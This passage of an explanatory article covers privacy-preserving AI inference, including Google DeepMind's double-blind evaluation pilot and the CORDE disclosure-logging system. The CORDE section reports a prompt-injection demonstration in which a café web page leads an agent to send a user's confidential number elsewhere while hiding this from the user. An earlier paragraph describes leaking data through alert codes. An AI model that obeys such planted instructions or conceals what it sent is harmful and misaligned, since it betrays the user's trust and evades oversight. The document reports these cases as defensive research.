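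The model itself may be less of an obstacle to proving non-retention than it seems. A proof could treat a large model's billions of numbers as fixed data, even though nobody fully understands what they do. It would have to show that the server sends the results only to the user and then erases its working memory.

The rest of the server is a bigger problem. The proof would have to include the operating system, the drivers and the program that schedules many users' requests at once, whereas Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs. It would also need a model of the GPU and its firmware, while all three projects modelled ordinary processors. A provider could reduce the work by confining the AI model to a compartment with no storage or network access and proving only that the small program controlling what leaves the compartment works correctly.

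If someone wrote such a proof about the compiled program, it would work very well with attestation, because the proof would apply to a binary with a particular fingerprint and the phone could require that fingerprint from the server. Outsiders would not need a reproducible build, because the proof would not depend on the source code. They would still have to trust the chip and read the specification. Each new release would also need a new proof. The work on Signal took four weeks, which is slow for a service that changes every week, though the AI agents could probably reuse much of the previous proof.

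## Approving code that stays secret: Google DeepMind's double-blind test

A provider that refuses to publish its code can still limit what that code does with users' data by running it inside a container, a surrounding layer of software that blocks the code from sending anything out. If the container is public and attested, outsiders can check it without reading the code inside.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind tested a version of this with two outside evaluators. Google was not supposed to see the evaluators' test questions, which were like a user's private messages, and it did not want to show the evaluators its model and code.

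### Why providers keep code secret

Providers worry first about trade secrets, because the code that runs a model can reveal how the company built it and serves it cheaply. But the server software that loads settings, unpacks files and passes requests along contains few trade secrets, and most of the flaws in WhatsApp's, Apple's and Venice's systems were in this kind of software.

A company can publish its code without publishing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A rival who stole the weights could run the model, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a provider can encrypt them and decrypt them only inside the protected system. A thief would then have to break the same defences that protect users' prompts, so providers have their own reason to build such systems.

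Published code can also help attackers. NEAR AI's settings, for example, could have shown them that a password was missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. The argument for confidentiality is most convincing for the rules that detect misuse, since people who read them could learn to evade them. A provider could keep those rules in a secret file and publish the program that applies them.

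### Two parties with something to hide

Evaluators test AI models with sets of questions called benchmarks. If the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score means little. Evaluators who use a company's ordinary interface send the company their questions in readable form. They could instead run the test on their own copy of the model, but companies rarely agree to provide one. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

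AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes independent audits, ran one of the two tests, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied a program called PySyft to coordinate them.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

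### How to approve code without reading it

A TEE normally protects one user from the machine's operator. In a double-blind test, two parties share the machine, and each needs protection from the other. Protecting both is fairly easy if they can each read the program. Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could send their bank balances to a TEE that runs a short public program. The program names the richer one, deletes the balances and shuts down.

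But Google's code for running its model may contain secrets, and so may an evaluator's code for analysing the answers. Trask and colleagues solve this by breaking each program into smaller and smaller functions until each is too simple to be secret, such as one that adds two lists of numbers. AI developers take many of these functions from public libraries such as PyTorch.

The two parties agree on a list of allowed functions, none of which can send data out or write it anywhere it could leave from. Each party can then hide parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on the list.

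Suppose a model owner wants to hide four lines.

| What the hidden line does | On the allow-list? |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the numbers that represent the prompt by some of the weights | Yes |
| Adds the results together | Yes |
| Saves a copy of the prompt to disk | No |
| Sends that copy to another computer | No |

The check fails because of the last two lines. If the owner removes them, the evaluator sees two blacked-out lines and confirmation that both use only permitted functions. The evaluator still doesn't know what these lines calculate, but can be confident that they don't send the questions anywhere.

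The allow-list does not control what the hidden code puts in its answer. An answer can contain the whole prompt, so the parties also have to agree on who receives the answer.

### How the two sides run a test

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, neither side can start the job alone:

1. One party rents a TEE with a GPU from a cloud company. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
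2. Both parties ask the machine for a signed measurement of its software and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a dummy model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
4. The model owner uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either can black out parts of the code.
5. Each party receives the other's code from the TEE, with confirmation that the hidden parts obey the allow-list. It reviews the code and approves or rejects it.
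6. Once both have approved, the machine runs the job and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. The questions covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

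According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, only AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers. It then gave Google a confidential report with a small amount of numerical data, but nobody published a safety score for the model. AVERI took no payment for the work.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they take that figure from Nvidia's earlier measurements of the H100. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

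### What the attestation proved

The attestation gave AVERI evidence of which software the protected machine was running, but the pilot fell short of its design in three ways.

- **Unread code.** Gemini relied on some of Google's own functions as well as public ones. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or hold all of it to the allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
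- **Builds that outsiders cannot repeat.** The operating system's source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.
- **Google's role in verification.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the data centre and was part of the verification process, even though the test was supposed to hide the questions from Google. NCC Group had objected to a similar concentration of power in Private AI Compute. Google also had physical access to the machine, and the DDRop attack, published a month later, can forge measurements on Intel TDX.

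*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that to see the prompts Google would have had to abuse its verification service, its physical access or the code that AVERI could not inspect.

The pilot was still clearly better than sending the questions through Google's ordinary interface, where only a contract and Google's logging rules would have protected them. It protected well against accidents, such as an engineer copying logged questions into training data.

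### From one test to millions of users

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) had already described a prototype that ran a model and audit code in a sandbox inside a TEE. Users could later check that the model answering them was the one the auditor had tested. The TEE had no GPU, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. GPUs with confidential computing avoid most of this slowdown, though Faisal reports that OpenAI is still adding the protected capacity it needs to offer Private Inference widely.

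In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every user session gets a fresh virtual machine with empty memory. That would be expensive for a large service, because providers save money by processing many people's requests together on the same GPU.

Sharing a machine also creates a leak that the double-blind test did not have to address. Suppose Alice asks about a diagnosis while a dishonest employee of the provider sends a request from an ordinary account. Hidden code that handles both requests could copy Alice's question into the employee's answer. The code would need no network access or forbidden function, and the container would deliver the answer normally. To prevent this, the provider could publish the code that combines requests and keep secret only the calculations for a single request.

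Answers can also leak the provider's secrets. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might extract a model by prompting it, which neither the TEE nor the sandbox prevents.

If the container works, the provider could replace the secret code every day without a new review. Only changes to the container or the allow-list would need another check. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, names software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the challenges.

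A public service also has no counterparty like AVERI, whose staff could ask about the unread code and decide whether to accept it. An app can do only the routine checks. The journal app that jer and extro describe, for instance, rejects processors with outdated firmware and sends nothing if any check fails, but somebody still has to decide which server software it should accept. Volunteers or a hired auditor could do this for everyone, and it would take less work if the container were small and rarely changed.

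### Declaring what leaves the server

Some services have to send some data out. For example, an AI agent that looks up a café's opening hours has to send a request to the café's website. Providers also want to know about misuse, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends the company the category and severity of each alert but not the prompt.

Even such small signals can add up. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, each alert could have 32 different values, and a program written to leak data could encode a ten-digit account number in seven alerts.

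*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a rule for these cases in November, called "Confine or Declare". User data, and anything derived from it, stays inside the protected service by default. Before any of it leaves, the service must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. The paper's system, CORDE, keeps the log in a separate TEE and sends the data only after the log has confirmed the entry.

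CORDE labels each piece of data with the user it came from, and anything the program calculates from it gets the same label. The functions that send data out accept only data that is already in the log. An automatic checker also searches the code for other ways data could leave, such as writing to a file.

The log numbers each user's entries so that the provider cannot remove one without being detected. If Alice has 12 entries, the log signs the number 12 together with a fresh random number from Alice's app. If only 11 entries arrive, the app detects that one is missing. The provider might also keep two logs and show Alice the harmless one. Each log therefore has its own key, and before sending any data, the app checks that the server is using the log with the expected key.

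### A secret sent to a café's website

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with invented data. A user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another web address without mentioning this to the user. The agent obeyed and told the user only that the café was open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

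The log showed the outgoing request, including the number. The user could then report the problem to the provider without revealing the number again. A second AI agent read the saved conversation inside the protected service and traced the request to the web page. The agent's report to the provider left out the number and also went into the log.

In a larger test, the researchers gave an agent 723 tasks involving simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, a difference of 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, but it did equally badly without CORDE.

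The log could record 877 entries per second, enough for about 7,300 such tasks at once. A million simultaneous tasks would need about 137 such logs. Shiina and colleagues suggest giving each customer organisation its own log, which is possible because users need to see only their own entries.

### What the log leaves unproved

CORDE gives the user evidence of a leak like the one in the café example afterwards but does not stop it, and the evidence helps only if someone looks at it. The average task made 18.5 outside requests, so a person who ran 20 tasks a day would have about 370 entries to read. The stated reasons for the requests may not help much. In the café example, the reason was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit almost any request. An app on the user's phone could search the entries for names and account numbers, but it would miss data that the provider had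 disguised.

Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will not disguise data, because the suspicious entry would stay in the log. The assumption is plausible for a company that depends on its reputation, but less so if a government orders it to cooperate in secret.

The log's old entries can also become unreadable if too many of its machines crash at once. The user's app then reports an error, but the user may be unable to tell whether the loss was an accident or a cover-up.

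The tests do not prove mathematically that data cannot leave without a log entry. The automatic checker examined 41,622 low-level program statements in under eight minutes, but it skipped several components that Shiina and colleagues chose to trust, including the login system, the software that writes to the log, and vLLM, the open-source program that runs the model. The analysis also leaves out core dumps and leaks through timing.

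If vLLM sent a prompt out by itself, the log would not record it. A company with secret code for running its model would probably use that code instead of vLLM, and users would have even less reason to trust it. The company would therefore need to combine the log with a container that blocks the secret code from accessing the network and disk.
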